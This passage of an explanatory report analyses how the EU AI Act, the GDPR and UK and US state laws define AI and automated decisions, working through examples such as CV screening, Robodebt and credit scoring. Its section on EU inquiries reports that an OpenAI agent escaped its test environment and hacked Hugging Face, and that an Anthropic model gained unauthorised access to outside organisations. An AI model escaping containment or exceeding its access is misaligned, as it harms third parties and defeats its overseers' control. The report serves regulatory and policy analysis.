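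The requirement that a system infer excludes the spreadsheet. Recital 12 excludes software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and the guidelines call the capability to infer indispensable. They also treat inference as the source of a system's autonomy, so the autonomy requirement excludes almost nothing by itself.

Two families of techniques count as inference under the guidelines. One is machine learning. The other is reasoning from facts and rules that experts have encoded, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. The guidelines leave out:

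- basic data processing, such as a database search for last month's customers
- software that only describes data, such as a chart of sales by region
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a fixed formula
- simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average
- some software that speeds up established mathematical methods, such as a learned shortcut inside a weather simulation.

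Some of these exclusions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The chess program is excluded, although the guidelines list search methods among the techniques that count as AI. A diagnostic program counts as AI even if doctors supplied all its rules, while other software that follows rules written by people does not. The guidelines are also unclear about regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data. One sentence can be read as excluding linear and logistic regression altogether, or only software that makes them faster. If they are excluded altogether, a bank could refuse loans using a six-variable formula learned from past customers without being covered by the AI Act. The White House memo M-25-21 would treat such a formula as AI if a federal agency used it.

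The AI Act does not cover the fixed rule that suspends late claimants' payments, and neither do M-25-21 and New York's LOADinG Act. All three definitions require a technical ability that the rule lacks.

The European Commission's guidelines recognise a difference in authority. When recruitment software suggests a candidate, the suggestion is a recommendation if a person evaluates it and a decision if it takes effect automatically. But both kinds of output count under the definition in Article 3(1). The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

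### Which uses are high-risk

The main set of duties applies to "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system and market it under their own name, and others fall on deployers, the organisations that use it. The law firm Jones Day's briefing *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database among the obligations.

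Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first, based on product safety law, covers a system that is a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an outside assessment under its own safety rules. The scan reader from the first section would usually qualify as a medical device, whether or not a doctor decides what happens next.

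Automation alone doesn't make something a safety component. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), a set of amendments adopted that July, excludes from this category AI that serves only non-safety aspects of functions such as automation, convenience or efficiency. The exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. Software that controls a lift's brakes would be a safety component, but software that sends an empty lift to the busiest floor probably would not, even if no person supervises it.

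The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* quotes the Commission as calling these areas "particularly susceptible" to the risks AI poses. The fraud-ranking program from the previous section would probably be high-risk in the EU if an agency used it to decide whose benefits to stop.

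A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. One of four conditions must hold:

1. The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications.
2. It improves the result of work a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished letter.
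3. It checks past decisions for patterns or deviations, such as a teacher's unusually harsh marks, and does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
4. It prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing documents.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. A document-sorting tool would lose the exemption if it also predicted which applicants would resign within a year.

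The exemption, like the test for high-impact uses in M-25-21, is close to a test of effective authority. The rule on profiling instead depends on the work the system does. It applies even if the official who receives a profile promises to ignore it, so regulators don't have to prove how much the official relied on it.

Providers initially decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, much as the armed services do under the Pentagon's directive. But the provider of an exempt system must record its reasons before selling the system, register it in the EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

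### Systems that recognise faces and emotions

Most Annex III entries describe a decision about someone's life, such as who gets a job or a school place, but the biometric entries describe what the machine detects. They cover emotion recognition, the sorting of people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, and remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing them with a database.

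Under the Act, a shop camera that labels customers as angry or calm can be high-risk even if it only displays the label to a guard. A definition based on authority to act would exclude the camera because it can't stop anyone at the door. A definition based on the human work replaced would include it if human-like perception were enough, but perhaps not if the definition required that a shop had once paid someone to read customers' faces.

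The biometric entry excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. A fingerprint reader that unlocks a phone is therefore outside the category, although it has full authority over the lock and acts without anyone's approval. The exclusion makes sense in terms of risk, because the phone's owner chose to use the reader and usually has a passcode as well, while a passer-by may not know that a camera has identified them.

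The AI Act bans some biometric uses of AI instead of classifying them as high-risk. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and largely bans the police from using biometrics to identify people in public spaces in real time. Exceptions to the police ban include searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes.

### A CV-screening tool in three versions

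Suppose a company sells a program that helps employers handle job applications. The program uses machine learning, so it meets the definition of an AI system. Annex III covers systems for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications and screen CVs, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The program comes in three versions.

| What the tool does | Classification | Main reason |
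|---|---|---|
| Puts all applications into the same layout | Usually not high-risk | It performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't evaluate applicants |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | It influences selection and profiles applicants |
| Rejects applicants by itself | High-risk | It makes the selection decision and profiles applicants |

The version that changes the layout qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption as long as it leaves the content unchanged. If it added a score for "leadership potential", it would be profiling applicants and so would be high-risk. A simple tool can also influence decisions by making mistakes. If it dropped foreign qualifications from 30 of 1,000 applications, a recruiter who saw only the new layout might reject all 30 people for lacking a degree they have. The provider would then find it hard to argue that the tool doesn't affect the outcome.

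The ranking version is high-risk even though a recruiter makes every decision. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May 2026. According to Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, employment tools may be high-risk under the draft when they materially influence decisions, even if a person makes the final one. The ranking also evaluates each applicant's likely performance at work, so the rule on profiling blocks the exemption in any case. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target date for the final guidelines.

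The third version is in the same category as the second, and the same basic duties apply. It may also fall under the EU's data protection rule on automated decisions. A definition based on authority to act would separate the two versions and might exempt the second, a ranking tool, because a recruiter approves each rejection.

For applicants, however, the two versions can have the same result. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the other 950 people have lost their chance without anyone opening theirs. A tool that automatically rejected those 950 would leave the recruiter with the same 50 people. The AI Act is right to treat the two versions alike in that situation. The case for equal treatment is weaker if the recruiter reads all 1,000 applications and uses the ranking only to decide what order to read them in, but a regulator can't easily tell in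 advance which kind of recruiter will buy the tool.

The Act treats ranking people differently from changing a layout, which looks like defining autonomy by the human work replaced, with the threshold set at judging people. This distinction applies only within the uses the Act lists. A program that used the same method to rank films for a viewer would still be an AI system but would not be high-risk. A program that rejected every applicant who ticked "no" beside "driving licence" would probably not be an AI system, even if it rejected 400 people without a recruiter's involvement.

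### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Autonomy therefore matters more here than in the Act's definition of an AI system, because a high-risk system that acts by itself needs stronger oversight than one that waits for approval.

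The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or choose not to use the system
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

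Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. The tool that rejects applicants by itself could comply if trained staff monitored it, could stop it and could reinstate people it had wrongly rejected. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which should rule out a temporary worker who may press the button but not question the software.

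Naming automation bias in the law is useful, but requiring awareness of it is a modest step. Training did not protect the doctors in Qazi's trial from wrong advice. Judging by an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, software that asked recruiters to record their own view before seeing the ranking would probably help more. Article 14 leaves this design choice to the provider. Like M-25-21, it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, although a very low catch rate would be good evidence that the oversight is ineffective.

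The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a system produces 1,000 false matches and one reviewer catches 80% of them, 200 get through. A second reviewer with the same catch rate reduces this to 40, if their errors are independent. If each catches only 10%, the second reduces the number from 900 to 810, which hardly justifies paying another reviewer.

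Two reviewers will find it difficult to judge independently when they look at the same blurred photograph, or when the second can see that the first has agreed. A provider could hide the first answer from the second reviewer and mix known false matches into the queue to measure how many each reviewer catches. The Act lets EU or national law waive the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if that law considers the check disproportionate. A false match in those areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the waiver removes the check where a mistake may be most serious.

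### General-purpose models and AI agents

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which developers build into chatbots and other products. The most demanding of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons as examples.

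The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to do that many. A provider can try to show that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

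Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model. The criteria are the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the computing power, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the numbers of business and individual users. The criterion on capabilities includes how well the model learns new tasks, its level of autonomy and the tools it can access.

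Autonomy is therefore one piece of evidence among many, and nobody has to prove that a model is allowed to act without approval. Including tools makes sense because a model that can run programs and send data over the internet poses different risks from one that can only write text. But customers partly determine which tools a model can use. A developer might test a model with a calculator and a search engine, and a customer might later connect it to a terminal. An assessment of only the tools present at launch would miss this change.

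Providers of models in the systemic-risk group must evaluate them, including by testing them as an attacker would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Unlike the high-risk rules for systems, these duties apply however customers use the model.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, and the Commission does not appear to have issued guidelines devoted to them. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale. These organisations use the codes when applying for official approval, to show which technologies they are competent to assess. Agents share a code with other emerging technologies, and the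 code creates no duties for companies that build agents.

As with other AI systems, an agent's use determines whether it is high-risk. An agent that buys office supplies with a company card may spend thousands of euros without approval and still be outside Annex III. If the company then has it shortlist job applicants, that use is high-risk, and the company may take on the duties of a provider because it changed the system's purpose. The original supplier must generally help with documents and technical access, but under the amended text it does not have to if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The supplier of a general-purpose agent could therefore leave much of the work to its customers by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms.

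This arrangement handles familiar decisions about people fairly well. It is less suited to an agent that deletes a company's files or empties its bank account, because neither action has to involve a use listed in Annex III. The rules on systemic risk may cover the underlying model, but they don't specify what permissions a customer should give the agent.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

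The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so Parliament and the Council postponed most of these rules. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the first bans |
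| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that produce sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

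Article 14 will therefore not apply to the two high-risk CV-screening versions until December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

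The exemption for older systems creates a problem for definitions based on authority. Suppose a company starts selling a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 with an automatic rejection mode that customers can switch on later. If an employer switches it on in 2029, the tool gains the authority to reject applicants, but its design arguably hasn't changed. The employer could then reject people automatically with software that never went through the high-risk assessment. Regulators could avoid this by treating switching on such a mode as a significant change.

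### The military and research exclusions

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. A European army could use software like Maven or Lavender without meeting the high-risk rules. The exclusion would not cover a police force that used the same software to find suspects. Like M-25-21's exclusion for national security systems, it depends on where people use the software.

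The Act has two exclusions for research. The first covers AI developed and used solely for scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It would cover a laboratory test of an unfinished scan reader on stored scans, but not a hospital trial on real patients.

This second exclusion is reasonable for software that can do little harm before release, because developers need to test faulty prototypes, and fully assessing each one would be slow and wasteful. But a model that can use a terminal may be able to attack other computers during a test.

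### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. On 2 August, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers.

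The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

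In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

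Lawyers disagree over whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks Parliament and the Council would have to update the law if the exemption for testing does cover models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

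The Commission could argue, among other things, that an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world test, which the exemption doesn't cover. This fits the fact that the victims' systems were real. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data, and an accidental break-in is hard to describe that way.

The argument about internal use has some support in recital 97, which would exempt a company from the model rules when it uses its own model purely internally, as long as the use isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. Breaking into another organisation's systems could affect the rights of people whose data that organisation holds. But the recital doesn't establish that every internal test counts as a release, and the Commission would be stretching the ordinary meaning of the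 word if it claimed that.

The duty to assess systemic risk looks more promising, because it expressly covers risks from a model's development, sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could answer that the duty applies only to models they put on the EU market, and MLex describes the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face as unreleased. The argument that a company breached the duty would be stronger if it later released the same model without dealing with the risk.

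None of these arguments depends on whether the models had permission to enter the other systems. The tests gave the models tools, and the models were capable enough to get in using them. Lagodinsky's point that the risk begins when the technology is available, not when the public can buy it, is convincing for such models. The exemption would match the risk better if it required secure containment and incident reports for tests of models that can attack outside computers, without adding requirements for ordinary prototypes.

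Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, its remedies are limited. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. The Act does let the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but Scannell is right that it relies on fines to enforce the request, and a withdrawal may achieve little if people can still reach the model online. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in turnover could owe €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information or blocking an evaluation, as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web. It could therefore penalise a company that obstructed its questions about a test even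 if a court later decided that the test itself was exempt.

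## Laws on automated decisions about people

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry written by APRA, the country's banking regulator. Most legal definitions of AI would exclude the scheme, but laws on automated decisions are more likely to cover it because they mainly concern how an organisation reaches a decision about a person, whatever technology it uses.

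### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a recipient earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures show what employers paid them over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt compared the tax figures with the earnings people had reported. When they didn't match, the department asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not reply or could not produce records, the software spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

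Suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then studies on benefits for the other half and earns nothing. The software averages the year's income of A$20,800 (13 × A$1,600) over 26 fortnights, which gives A$800 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the software calculates an overpayment of A$300 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. These add up to a calculated debt of A$3,900, although the student reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

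Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

Before Robodebt, staff usually looked for evidence of what a person had earned each fortnight before raising a debt. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the department's estimate, sometimes with payslips that were more than five years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. When they did not reply, the software used the averaged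 estimate.

The Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of them to repay almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. These figures come from *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report.

Tribunals struck down many individual debts based on averaged income, but each ruling corrected only one person's debt, and the scheme kept applying the formula to everyone else. The government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019, when it also conceded in a court case that a debt calculated this way was invalid. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts that rested even partly on averaging, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts.

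The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023. Albanese's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The software did what officials had designed it to do, and the commission described the scheme as a costly failure of public administration, not as a software fault that better programming would have fixed.

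Robodebt would probably not be an AI system under the EU AI Act, because people wrote all its rules and it inferred nothing from data in the Act's sense. The White House memo M-25-21 and New York's current LOADinG Act exclude it for similar reasons. The FAA's broad definition of automation would cover it, because staff used to do the comparison. A definition based on the authority to act would also cover Robodebt, unless the definition required the system to choose among courses of action, as the Defense Science Board's does.

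### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article restricts decisions, even when the processing behind them is simple arithmetic. Demanding repayment of a benefit has a legal effect, so a European version of Robodebt that sent out debt notices without human involvement would fall under Article 22.

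An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A welfare agency would normally need the exception for decisions authorised by law. Robodebt could hardly have qualified, since the department had no legal basis even for treating averages as debts.

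Read literally, the word "solely" would let an agency escape Article 22 by having an official click "confirm" on each debt. European regulators rejected that reading early. A 2019 post by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, summarised its own and EU guidance that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation, must have the authority and competence to go against it, and should not routinely apply it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) highlighted that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

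### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

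OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her request. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges worked through three conditions, all of which must hold for Article 22 to apply:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
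2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because a computer produced the score from personal data.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the Wiesbaden court, a bank that received too low a score refused the loan in almost all cases.

The judges ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore needs one of the three exceptions, even though a person at the bank signs the refusal.

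The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The bank would owe applicants an explanation of the scoring but could not give one, because it generally doesn't have the information. SCHUFA could explain its scoring, but the rules on automated decisions would not require it to.

The ruling gives legal weight to effective authority. The bank has the formal authority to lend, but SCHUFA's score determines most refusals. However, Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. Other cases will need their own evidence. If one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and another refuses 55%, the same calculation might count as a decision at the first bank but only as advice at the second. A scoring company may not know how its customers use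 its scores, so it would be sensible to ask them or assume that they follow the score.

The Court of Justice ruled on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A useful explanation might show how different personal data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed without one particular unpaid bill. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs that secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

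The EU may soon relax Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), which is separate from the similarly named amendments to the AI Act, proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. The draft would have replaced the right not to face automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

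National governments moved the text back towards the existing rule. The Council of the EU's April working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept a prohibition with limited exemptions. It also clarified that, under the contract exception, an automated decision can be "necessary" even if a person could have made it. A later Council draft contained the same clarification. Lenders would benefit most, because they could automate refusals without proving that a person couldn't make the decision. Applicants could still demand human intervention afterwards.

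EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They can begin negotiating a final text with the European Parliament once Parliament has its own position, which it had not reached by the next day, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The present Article 22 applies until Parliament and the governments agree.

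### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Article 22A of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change also replaced a general ban with exceptions with a general permission subject to safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

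The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what a reviewer should do and be able to do:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, with suitable training
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

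Reviewers should meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because its designers never see the individual cases. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

A bank that buys a score calculated by a secret method may struggle to meet the last criterion. If the clerk sees only the number 412, they can't consider the factors behind it or notice that one of them is another person's debt. Even with full authority to approve the loan, the clerk may then have no basis for deciding whether to do so.

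Elsewhere, the draft guidance defines a decision more narrowly. A system must evaluate or analyse personal information, not merely apply a rule a person has already set. The ICO's example of merely applying a rule is a shop that automatically rejects certain payment cards. On that reading, the fixed rule that suspends a payment when a form is late might again be excluded, despite its effect on a family's income. Robodebt is harder to classify. Its designers set the formula in advance, but the software used it to estimate each person's fortnightly earnings, which looks like an evaluation of their finances. The ICO could remove the doubt by excluding only rules whose results don't have significant effects.

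### California and Colorado

California's regulations apply when a business runs personal data through a computer to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", in the wording that the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes. A business "substantially replaces" human decision-making only if it uses the output to decide without human involvement. In practice, then, the definition depends on authority, though its wording resembles one based on the human work replaced.

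The regulations set three requirements for human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output and use it to decide, must review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The wording is shorter than the ICO's but sets much the same requirements.

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed a wider test. Its November 2024 draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by producing a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. The agency dropped that part after businesses objected, so the rules now don't cover a system if a person carefully reviews its output.

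The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed references to artificial intelligence from the regulations. One commenter feared that companies would then call their algorithms AI to escape the rules. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that replaces human decisions. A simple formula can therefore qualify. Calculators and spreadsheets are exempt only as long as they don't replace human decision-making. The regulations bind businesses, not government departments, so they would not have covered an agency running a scheme like Robodebt.

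The duties apply to significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education and finance. According to National Law Review, people can opt out of automated processing in some situations and can learn how a business used it in a decision about them. A business often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. National Law Review reports that companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

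Colorado passed a much more demanding law in 2024 but never applied it. The law covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and housing, and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable.

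Under Colorado's new test, the duties apply if the technology's output materially influences the decision. A score can do that even if a competent person considers it and makes the decision, so hiring a reviewer does not remove the duties. In this respect, Colorado's test is closer to M-25-21's test for high-impact uses than to California's test.

### One loan refusal under four laws

Suppose an outside company scores a loan applicant below the bank's cut-off, and a clerk refuses the application. Over the past year, the clerk has refused all 1,200 applicants below the cut-off and approved everyone above it. The clerk may have simply followed the score each time, or studied each file and agreed with it.

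| Law | The clerk copies the score | The clerk studies each file and agrees |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Covered, at least for the scoring company | Probably still covered for the scoring company, if the score plays a determining role |
| UK, Article 22A | Covered, with safeguards | Not covered |
| California | Meets the definition, but an exemption probably applies | Not covered |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Covered | Covered if the score influenced the outcome |

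The California exemption comes from the state's privacy law, which excludes personal information already covered by a federal financial privacy law. Most of a bank's loan files therefore fall outside the rules, even though the regulations list lending as a significant decision. The same clerk's involvement would matter more in a decision about a job or a flat.

It is uncertain how UK courts would treat the scoring company. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and does not bind them, although they may take it into account. A UK applicant has a clearer claim against the bank.

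The clerk could have agreed with the score 1,200 times without copying it, if the score is excellent. But suppose the score wrongly rejects 1% of these applicants, or 12 people, and a careful clerk would notice each error half the time. The chance of a careful clerk noticing none of them is 0.5 to the power of 12, or about 1 in 4,000. So either the score makes far fewer mistakes than that, or the clerk isn't checking.

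The bank may not know how many mistakes the score makes, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would get better evidence of whether the clerk is checking by planting test files, such as one that lists the bankruptcy of someone else with the applicant's name.

### Token reviewers

A rule that exempts decisions with human involvement gives companies a reason to use the least expensive involvement that qualifies. If a 30-second glance counts, a lender can avoid the duties that apply to automated decisions for far less than a proper review would cost.

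A hurried human review can leave applicants worse off than no review. Under the UK rules, if a bank's software refuses an applicant without human involvement, the applicant can obtain human intervention and contest the decision. If the bank persuades a regulator that a hurried clerk was meaningfully involved, the applicant loses those rights, although general data protection and consumer law still apply.

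Defenders of these tests reply that the law can set requirements for reviewers. The UK and California already do so for competence and authority, and under both sets of rules, someone who merely passes on the output does not count as human involvement. Neither sets a minimum review time, and a fixed one would be too long for a simple file and too short for a complicated one. A regulator could instead compare how long reviewers spend on a file with how long it takes to read. This would identify reviewers who could not have read the file, such as someone who decides on 12 pages in 20 seconds.

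A clerk's power to overrule a score also depends on what happens to the clerk afterwards. If clerks have to justify every approval to a manager, most will learn to refuse low-scoring applicants, much as people in Beck's experiment accepted more errors when corrections took extra work. A good rule would therefore cover the effort and consequences of disagreeing with the score as well as the clerk's job description.

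The reply works if somebody checks the reviews. Without records or test cases, a regulator has to rely on the company's own account to judge how good a review was. Colorado's approach avoids part of this problem because applicants keep their rights when a person joins the process. It makes more sense to require good review as a duty than to let it exempt companies from all their other duties. Companies with excellent reviewers must still send notices and explanations, but that burden is small compared with the harm of wrongly refusing someone a home or job.

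### What regulators and auditors have found

The ICO examined how British employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers believed that the tools only supported their decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that many were making solely automated decisions. Hiring managers looked closely at candidates with high scores and were unlikely to review the others. In one case study, software labelled candidates red, amber or green, and a manager glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button to reject them and had instructions to review every score.

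One hiring round can thus contain both kinds of decision. A person properly assesses the successful candidates but rejects the others with a click, based on their scores. An employer that measured only its average review time could miss this. If a manager spends 15 minutes on each of 50 green candidates and two seconds on each of 450 red ones, the average is still more than a minute and a half.

The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they fully automated rejections. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) acknowledges that practice on meaningful human involvement is inconsistent more generally.

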